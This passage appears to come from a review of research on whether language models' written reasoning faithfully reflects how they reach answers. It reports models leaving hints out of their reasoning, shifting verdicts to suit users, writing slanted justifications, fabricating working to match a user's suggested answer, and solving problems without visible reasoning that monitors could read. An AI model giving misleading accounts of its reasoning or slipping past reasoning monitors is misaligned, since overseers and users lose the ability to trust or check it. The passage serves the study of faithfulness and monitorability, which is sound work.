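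The measure is a weak guide to any one explanation. If 20 responses switched to the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the hint, a single response has a 90% chance of omitting it, even though faithful@10 is 76%. Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure cannot be used to determine, for a given question, whether the hint shaped every response or the model was only occasionally faithful. They argue that the different curves make the second possibility unlikely. But occasional mentions can also produce a flat curve if they are rare enough. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6%.

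Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has around it. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response. Let $p_h$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions,

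$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out but substitute the reasoning the model wrote with it. In an invented example, the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding only the hint raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Replacing only the reasoning raises it to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 percentage points.

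Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that never mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With the answer in metadata, the direct effect generally dominated. So the reasoning was often part of how the hint changed the answer, rather than being added after the answer was fixed.

Reasoning can raise the probability of an answer without being an honest report of how the model reached it. If a model wrote a one-sided argument for C because a professor favoured C, pasting that argument into a fresh prompt would still raise the probability of C. A reader could follow the argument and not know that the model would have argued for B if the professor had not favoured C.

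The original finding therefore holds in a narrower form. Models often leave out something that decided their answer, which makes the explanation misleadingly incomplete. Hint tests do not show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer, that the model meant to deceive, or that some fixed percentage of its explanations is false. Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI use different methods for the tests they do report.

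### Reversed questions and edited details

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used plain factual questions instead. They asked whether X is larger, later or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

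Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument seems acceptable alone, but the model stopped comparing hemispheres when that comparison required it to answer yes.

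Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question to separate such patterns from stray errors. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and the less accurate version was the one whose right answer went against the lean. Of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

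Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks almost perfect on this test and poor on the hint test. The two results are compatible, because a model without a strong bias towards yes or no has no such bias to leave out of its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could accurately reflect faulty recall. But they found traces of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation.

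Hidden influences can also affect decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) produced pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. The model never cited religion, but described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

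One changed decision could be due to chance, so the researchers counted changes in both directions. Random changes should turn rejections into approvals about as often as the reverse. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. The effect is small, and nobody could have found it by reading individual explanations.

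### Predicting answers from an explanation

Each of these tests detects a particular omission. A broader test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer related questions, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

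*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured two qualities of such explanations. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that are correct. Generality is the variety of questions for which the explanation lets the reader make a prediction. For instance, an explanation about Muslims and pork covers fewer questions than one about people and meat.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, with the explanation that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was reasonable as a claim about Morocco, but it was wrong about how GPT-4 answers such questions. Precision on yes-or-no questions was around 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than an explanation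 written afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to produce explanations that people like may not make those explanations more faithful.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, since the reader might have predicted most of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had language models predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. They express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

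$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. For every model, its explanation of its answer to one case helped predict its answer to the other, with gains from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information an outsider lacks.

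Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the principle would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight on again.

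Mayne and colleagues also think hint tests become less useful as models improve, because once hints stop changing a model's answers, there are no cases to score. Prediction tests keep working, but their results depend heavily on which related questions are chosen. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, a reader also needs its estimate of a dollar bill's weight, so a wrong prediction would not count against the explanation. The cases in this study were also short and had two possible answers, and predicting a verdict on a long argument is probably harder.

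### Training models to pass the test

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model using a second language model's predictions of its answers. The original model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and answers it again without the cue. The second model, called the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

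The training does not penalise following the cue, only giving a misleading account of it. To avoid rewarding a model that reports an influence everywhere, Hase and Potts scored the results with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects from the reasoning, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as such. A model whose reasoning indicated an influence every time would have perfect recall, zero specificity and a score of zero.

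Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, the trained model scored 35 points higher than the best result from changing its reasoning effort. The improvement extended to persuasive cues absent from training, which suggests that the model learned more than a few set phrases.

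The improvement did not extend to every kind of cue or question. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions without cues, but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. In two of the four sets, the rise came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on one type of question did not help with the other. A model that reports one kind of influence well can therefore still be unreliable about others.

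One of their examples comes close to philosophical advice. A user says they ate a donut that their husband was saving and asks whether this was wrong, adding that they don't think it was. GPT-OSS-120B agreed, although it gave the opposite verdict when the user stated no opinion. Before training, its reasoning noted the user's view and then justified the verdict by calling the act minor. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The verdict was no better, but someone reading the reasoning would now know to give the verdict no weight.

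### Applying the test to an essay

A reader can run a small version of these tests when an AI system judges an argument. Suppose the system says an essay on the duty to vote succeeds. The reader can alter the author's name, the user's stated opinion or one of the premises, and see whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation accounts for any difference.

| What the reader changes | What should happen to the verdict | What would count against the explanation |
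|---|---|---|
| The attributed author | It stays the same, if the question is only whether the argument works | The verdict moves and the explanation cites only the argument |
| The user's stated opinion | It stays the same | The verdict moves towards the user's view without saying so |
| A premise that the explanation calls decisive | It changes | The verdict stays, perhaps with a new reason |
| A detail that the explanation calls irrelevant | It stays the same | The verdict changes |

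The comparison needs repeated runs in fresh conversations, with memory of earlier chats switched off and a fixed set of verdicts, such as "succeeds" or "fails". In an invented example, the system approves the essay in 8 of 20 runs when the author is an unknown student and in 17 of 20 when the author is a famous philosopher. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The name accounts for roughly nine of the 17 approvals. If only one of the 17 explanations mentions the author, the explanations omit most of the name's influence.

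An expert's report of an experiment deserves more trust than a stranger's, and an explanation that cites the author's identity as a reason for that trust may be faithful. But whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who wrote the argument.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that deference to a user often becomes visible only across several answers, since each may look coherent on its own. A reader can therefore compare the answers to three versions of the prompt, in which the user supports the essay's thesis, opposes it, or gives no opinion. A single version can mislead because a system that always took the same side would agree with any user who already held that view, without being influenced by them.

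Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, called FACE-Eval, on 15 open-weight models. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The users' preferences included utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges them by duties. The researchers counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm position when it knew nothing about the user. They also required the model's reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the preference.

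Every model stated such a decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same text came through a tool, such as a search of the user's files. Every model also did so more often when the text summarised the preference than when the model had to infer it from emails or notes. A system with access to someone's documents may therefore adapt its verdict to opinions the person never mentioned in the conversation. To test for this, the reader has to change or remove the documents as well as the prompt.

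Changing a premise takes more care, because an essay may support its thesis in several ways. If the explanation is that the argument succeeds because voting takes almost no effort, the reader can rewrite the essay so that voting requires a day's travel. Before giving the AI the new version, the reader should write down the verdict that the explanation implies, and ask someone who has not seen the explanation to predict it too. If the two predictions match, the explanation has added nothing, even if they are right. An unchanged verdict counts against the explanation only if, according to the explanation, the argument depends on voting being easy.

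These tests show how a system tends to behave. Because each run produces a new explanation, they give indirect evidence about the original explanation, and only if the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Someone who has only a finished essay, and does not know which model wrote it or what the user asked for, cannot run them.

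## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the conclusion

Anyone who can run the model can also stop it partway through its reasoning, alter what it has written and let it continue, while keeping the question the same. This can affect the answer because a model's next words depend partly on what it has already written. If the answer came from the reasoning, some of these changes should alter it.

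### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) set out four such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied all four to more recent models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The table shows how each edit would work on the problem about a triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

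| Edit | What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stops the reasoning before it gives the third side and asks for the answer at once | The model needed the missing steps | The model could already answer without them |
| Added mistake | Changes "the third side is 13 cm" to "14 cm" and lets the model continue | An answer of 31 cm suggests that the model used the written length | The model ignored the line or corrected it |
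| Paraphrase | Rewords the opening steps, keeps their meaning and lets the model continue | The exact wording mattered as well as the meaning | The model used the meaning of the steps, or ignored them |
| Filler | Replaces all the reasoning with dots | The model needed what the steps said | The model did not need the words, though it may have needed the extra passes through its layers |

If a text is faithful, the model's answer should therefore be sensitive to three of the edits but not to the paraphrase. Sun and colleagues score this sensitivity as the probability of the original answer before the edit minus its probability afterwards. If an inserted mistake lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, the score is 0.3, even though the model still prefers the same answer.

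### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early editing experiments gave evidence that written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. But a larger model is also more likely to have several ways to solve a problem, so an answer that stays the same after the reasoning is edited is ambiguous evidence.

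Suppose the researcher changes 13 cm to 14 cm and the model still answers 30 cm. Perhaps the model did not use the written reasoning. Or perhaps it did, but detected that 14 does not fit Pythagoras's theorem and went back to 13. The researcher can often tell these apart by reading what the model wrote next, but not if the model made the correction without writing it down. The model may also recover the 13 from other steps, for example if it has already written that the square of the third side is 169.

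Even a clean deletion doesn't settle whether the model used its written reasoning. A model that can answer without the reasoning may still have used it when it was available, just as a hiker who can reach the hut with only her phone may still have been navigating by map when she had both.

If the answer changes when the reasoning is edited, that is better evidence, but it shows only that the model responds to text it is given. The edited passage may be unlike anything the model would have written, and the model may be more likely to follow a mistake someone else inserted than to make that mistake itself. The reasoning can also be misleading even when the answer depends on it, since a model can write a slanted argument to suit a hint and then rely on that argument.

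### Measuring each step by resampling

Du and colleagues leave the model's text unedited and measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer.

Let $s_t$ be the question together with all the reasoning before step $t$, and let $a_t$ be the step that the model wrote next. The researchers let the model continue many times from $s_t$ and record how often it returns to its original answer. That share estimates $V(s_t)$. They then do the same from a point just after the step, which gives an estimate of $Q(s_t, a_t)$. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

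$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

A step's advantage is positive if the step made the original answer more likely and negative if it made that answer less likely. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1. They also calculate advantage by counting correct answers, but counting returns to the original answer is more relevant to faithfulness because it shows what led the model to its answer even when that answer was wrong.

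Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each point in the reasoning, too few to compare neighbouring points directly. In the worst case, a test with 50 on each side could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more, and detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 392 on each side. They therefore assume that the rate stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm divides the reasoning into these stretches and pools the continuations within each, so a stretch of 25 steps has 1,250. They count a jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that it exceeds 10 percentage points and it can be located at a single step from the data. Of the 17,310 proposed jumps, 7,563 met these criteria.

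Their main example is a competition geometry problem that a model eventually solved. At one point the model wondered whether it had made "an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. Much later it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and both look like routine self-checks. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of the point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%:

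$$A \approx 0.94 - 0.52 = 0.42.$$

That means roughly 26 of 50 continuations reached the original answer from just before the check, and 47 of 50 from just after it. A careful reader might have guessed that the second sentence mattered more because it is more specific, but nothing in it shows that it nearly settled the problem.

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics collections and had three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family answer each problem ten times. They also tested the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at much greater length. About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential without thinking mode, and a smaller share were with it. Without thinking mode, the steps most often consequential in its correct answers were those where it expressed uncertainty or checked its work. In its wrong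 answers, they were the steps where it stated the final answer, which suggests that it often came up with the wrong answer only at the very end.

Responses to harder problems were also more likely to contain at least one consequential step. Nearly all responses to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, contained one, but fewer responses to easier word problems did. This would make sense if models rely more on their reasoning when they cannot answer immediately.

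### What advantage does not measure

A step can be essential to an argument and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model gets the right value from any point, working out one part of the expression does not raise its chance of success, because continuations that start earlier work out the same part. Similarly, in the triangle problem, a model that always calculates the third side correctly gains nothing measurable from writing "13 cm", but it may be unable to find the perimeter without writing it.

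This affects how to read one of the study's results. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer before its first step, and stayed so throughout. That share rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models. Most of the improvement from thinking and from scale therefore came from these problems, which Du and colleagues describe as "effectively solved before the response begins", and little came from recoveries midway.

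That description goes beyond what was measured. The success rate before the first step comes from continuations in which the model writes out its reasoning in full. The result shows that success was predictable, but the model may still have needed the reasoning every time. Similarly, a student who gets nine in ten long multiplications right will probably get the next one right, but still needs to work it out on paper.

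The pattern was different for wrong answers. The models without thinking mode were locked into them from the start in only 1% to 3% of cases, and the thinking model in about 12%. In 59% of its wrong responses, the thinking model moved towards the answer gradually. A method that looks for single decisive steps can wrongly attribute such gradual movement to one step. When Du and colleagues simulated a change spread evenly over five steps, their procedure credited it to one step 81% of the time. They estimate that changes this even are a small minority of real cases.

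### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could judge a step's importance from its text, without resampling. They gave their smallest model's reasoning to four Qwen models and asked them to rate the advantage of every step. One of these judges was the smallest model itself, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The true labels are estimates from samples, so even a perfect judge could not score 100%. The researchers therefore estimated a ceiling by measuring how well half of the continuations predicted labels based on the other half. Larger judges did better than chance, but the best scored about a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the main collections and a sixth on a separate collection.

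Training the judges for the task helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest in the main collections, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, which is close to the ceiling, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right. Part of the gap may come from an easy cue, since the step that states a wrong answer is often the consequential one. Still, the judges were worst at finding the insights that led a model to a correct solution, which are the steps a reader of a proof would most like to find.

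The study used small and medium-sized models to judge the reasoning of small models on mathematics problems, and it did not test human readers. A mathematician might do better, but mathematicians are trained to see which steps an argument needs, which, as the geometry example shows, is different from seeing which step influenced the model. The method would also be hard to apply to other kinds of writing. Software can check whether two continuations both end in 204, but someone would have to judge whether two essays reach the same thesis. The method also takes a lot of computation, since fifty continuations from each of 300 steps come to 15,000. Each continuation must start from the model's full reasoning rather than a summary.

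### Answers that settle early

A cheaper way to follow an answer over time is to interrupt the reasoning repeatedly. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. At each point they inserted the marker that ends a model's reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, and recorded the answer that the model then gave. The result is a sequence

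$$A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n,$$

where $A_0$ is the answer before any reasoning and $A_n$ the answer after all of it. The sequence C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D contains one brief wobble, to B, and one lasting switch, to D. Wobbles were common, at about three per text on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so Datta and colleagues also produced smoothed sequences in which a new answer had to persist before it counted.

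Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Datta and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning explains a decision the model has already made.

The 32% figure depends on the mix of tasks. The study covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics, writing search queries and choosing a software tool. The answer almost never changed on tool choice, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers automatically stopped the reasoning once the answer seemed stable, they saved about 500 tokens per question but lost about 2% in accuracy, so the later text occasionally improved the answer.

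"Decide" may also be too strong a word. On multiple-choice questions, the method records only the most probable option at each point. Suppose a model starts with option C at 30% and the other three slightly lower, and its reasoning raises C to 95%. The method would record no switch, even though the reasoning had turned a near-guess into a firm answer. Resampling or a graded score would detect the change.

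Early commitment is more worrying when something other than the merits of the case has settled the answer. Du and colleagues tested this on 100 real accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. They asked the small Qwen model for its verdict, with and without a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint raised the share of verdicts in the writer's favour from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, then, even a step that mentioned the hint made no difference to the verdict. This means that a model's written reasoning can acknowledge an influence without that acknowledgement being part of how the influence worked.

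Text that a model writes after its answer has settled can still be a good justification, as a proof is for a theorem that a mathematician first guessed. When a user asks a model to prove a given theorem, the question fixes the conclusion, so counting changes of answer would reveal nothing. Text written after the answer has settled is less useful to a reader who wants to treat the model's verdict as the result of weighing the arguments. If the model had the same verdict on an essay before considering any objections, the reader should not assume that it weighed them.

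### Problems solved without written reasoning

Models can now solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which researchers have often assumed they would need to do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is the need for visible working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

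OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning largely to the first stage of training. Models that predicted text better after that stage were also better at solving problems this way, and some changes to the network's design helped too. Because developers pursue better prediction anyway, OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less dependable guide as models grow more capable.

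A model may still use the reasoning it writes, but readers can no longer assume without a test that a problem was too hard for the model to solve any other way. The simplest test is to ask for the answer with reasoning switched off and see how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds only with reasoning, the reasoning contributed something. Replacing the words of the reasoning with dots would then show whether their content mattered or only the additional computation. Asking a chatbot to "just give the answer" is not enough, because the product may generate reasoning that it does not display.

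A model may well be unable to produce a long research proof without writing out its steps, so written reasoning is probably still necessary there. Researchers disagree about how far that makes the reasoning trustworthy. Du and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. They also cite Levy and colleagues (2025), who argue that written reasoning is better understood as stored intermediate work than as a message to a reader. On that view, reasoning the model needs could still mislead a reader.

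*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity and tests four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. At three of those levels, it reports cases where the model needed its written reasoning to reach its answer, but reading that reasoning failed to reveal what it should have. Necessity is therefore evidence that the text helped produce the conclusion, but it does not show that the text means what it appears to mean.

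### Do the tests agree?

These tests don't all measure the same quality, and they often disagree, so it matters which one a researcher chooses. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on work by Zaman and Srivastava in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test for faithfulness passed other faithfulness tests.

Comparing verdicts on existing texts shows that tests differ, but not what each of them rewards. Sun and colleagues therefore trained models to do well on one test and checked whether they improved on the others. Their method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

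1. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same question.
2. One test scores them all.
3. The researchers train the model on the results, either by having it imitate the highest-scoring text or by teaching it to prefer that text to the lowest-scoring one.
4. The retrained model answers questions again, and all the tests score its new reasoning.

If $f_i$ is the test used in training and $f_j$ another test, the transfer from one to the other is

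$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c),$$

where $c$ is reasoning from the original model and $c'$ is reasoning from the model trained on $f_i$. A positive number means that training for the first test also improved the result on the second.

The study used three models with four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about elementary science and one about logic. It covered Lanham's four edits and two further tests. The first estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the reasoning, and compares the two patterns. The second changes the model by making it unlearn the knowledge expressed in one step, then checks whether its answer changes. The researchers left out hint tests because the results depend so heavily on what counts as an admission.

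Training on one of the four edits improved the score on another in 45 of 72 combinations for the science questions and 51 of 72 for logic. If the tests were unrelated, about half of the combinations should have improved by chance, so the tests are related, but only weakly. The scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions show how uneven the transfer was. Higher is better in the first three columns of scores, and the paraphrase score should be close to zero.

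| Test used in training | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled the added-mistakes score, but it slightly worsened the early-answering score and moved the paraphrase score further from zero. A researcher who reported only the added-mistakes score would think the model had become far more faithful, even though early answering had not improved. Training on filler improved the early-answering score more than training on early answering did.

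Across all the models and both sets of questions, training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrase test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other three tests reward it for changing its answer. A model trained to react to alterations may therefore start reacting to harmless ones.

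Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more consistently, in 24 of 30 combinations for science and 23 of 25 for logic. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend it as a training target. However, it examines only knowledge that the reasoning states, so it cannot detect an influence that the reasoning leaves out. It is also hard to apply to mathematics, because making a model unlearn a number or a plus sign that appears in one reasoning step may damage all of its arithmetic.

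In one of their examples, a model was told that rest is good for health and asked for a good strategy to improve health. It chose a spa trip. Before training, it reasoned that the main benefit of a spa trip was often cosmetic treatment or stress relief, which might not improve health, and so argued against its own choice. After training, its reasoning connected the trip to rest. Most of the improvement on the editing tests came from this kind of closer match between reasoning and answer. Although a mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong, a model could also produce a match by writing a neater rationalisation, so a match is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

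Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the six tests is valid. Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasoning to check the tests against it, so each test is only a proxy, and the tests could agree because they share a flaw. Zaman and Srivastava built a partial substitute for that check by editing a model's knowledge to produce pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was faithful. They could then see whether a test ranked the faithful explanation higher. This can expose a bad test, but a test that detects causes planted by researchers may still miss those a model acquired in training.

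## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal workings

Most of the tests described so far involve changing a text and observing the effect on the answer. Researchers who can read and alter a model's activations can look for the steps that produced the answer and compare them with the steps in the explanation.

### Tracing an answer through the model

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The substitute approximates what the neurons do with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it, and many features represent something recognisable, such as Texas.

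An attribution graph maps how the active features influenced each other and the next word on one particular prompt. In the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature might receive 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −2 from everything else, so its input would be 5 and most of it would come from "Dallas".

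Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku could have worked out that the state was Texas or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin", but "Dallas" features also favoured "Austin" directly. If Haiku had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would have been accurate but would have left out the direct route.

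Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers altered activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. Haiku answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

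This swap is the best evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step. If the "Texas" features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have changed it. The researchers also grouped and labelled the features before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

### An explanation that doesn't match

Haiku also correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes to this answer. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two routes together gave 95.

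When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

The model did not carry the 1 as its explanation says, although it did use a memorised result for 6 and 9. The explanation is still a complete justification, and anyone who follows it can confirm that the answer is 95. The inaccuracy would matter more to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because a faulty estimate could make an answer wrong by ten even in a sum with nothing to carry. The schoolbook method gives no reason to expect that error.

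Interventions also support the lookup step in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The same feature, for 6 and 9, was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year should be 1995, because volume numbers count from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

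A third case is closer to the slanted arguments that hint tests look for. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working consistently ended at those answers. On a problem with the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

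A calculator would also have exposed the false step, since the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, but it would not have shown that the model chose its number to fit the user's answer. Without knowing that, a reader might assume the error was a simple slip and see no reason to distrust the model's other calculations for users who had already stated a result.

Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find in this case, so it doesn't show how well the method works when nobody knows what to look for. Their graph also left out why the model used the suggestion at all.

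### What depends on the substitute

The substitute is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest substitute chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts that excluded the most predictable tokens. To study a single prompt, they therefore add corrections that make the substitute's activations and output match the original exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other features but are unexplained. For one disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

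Identical outputs can come from different methods. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well their graphs predicted the effects of altering a feature. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

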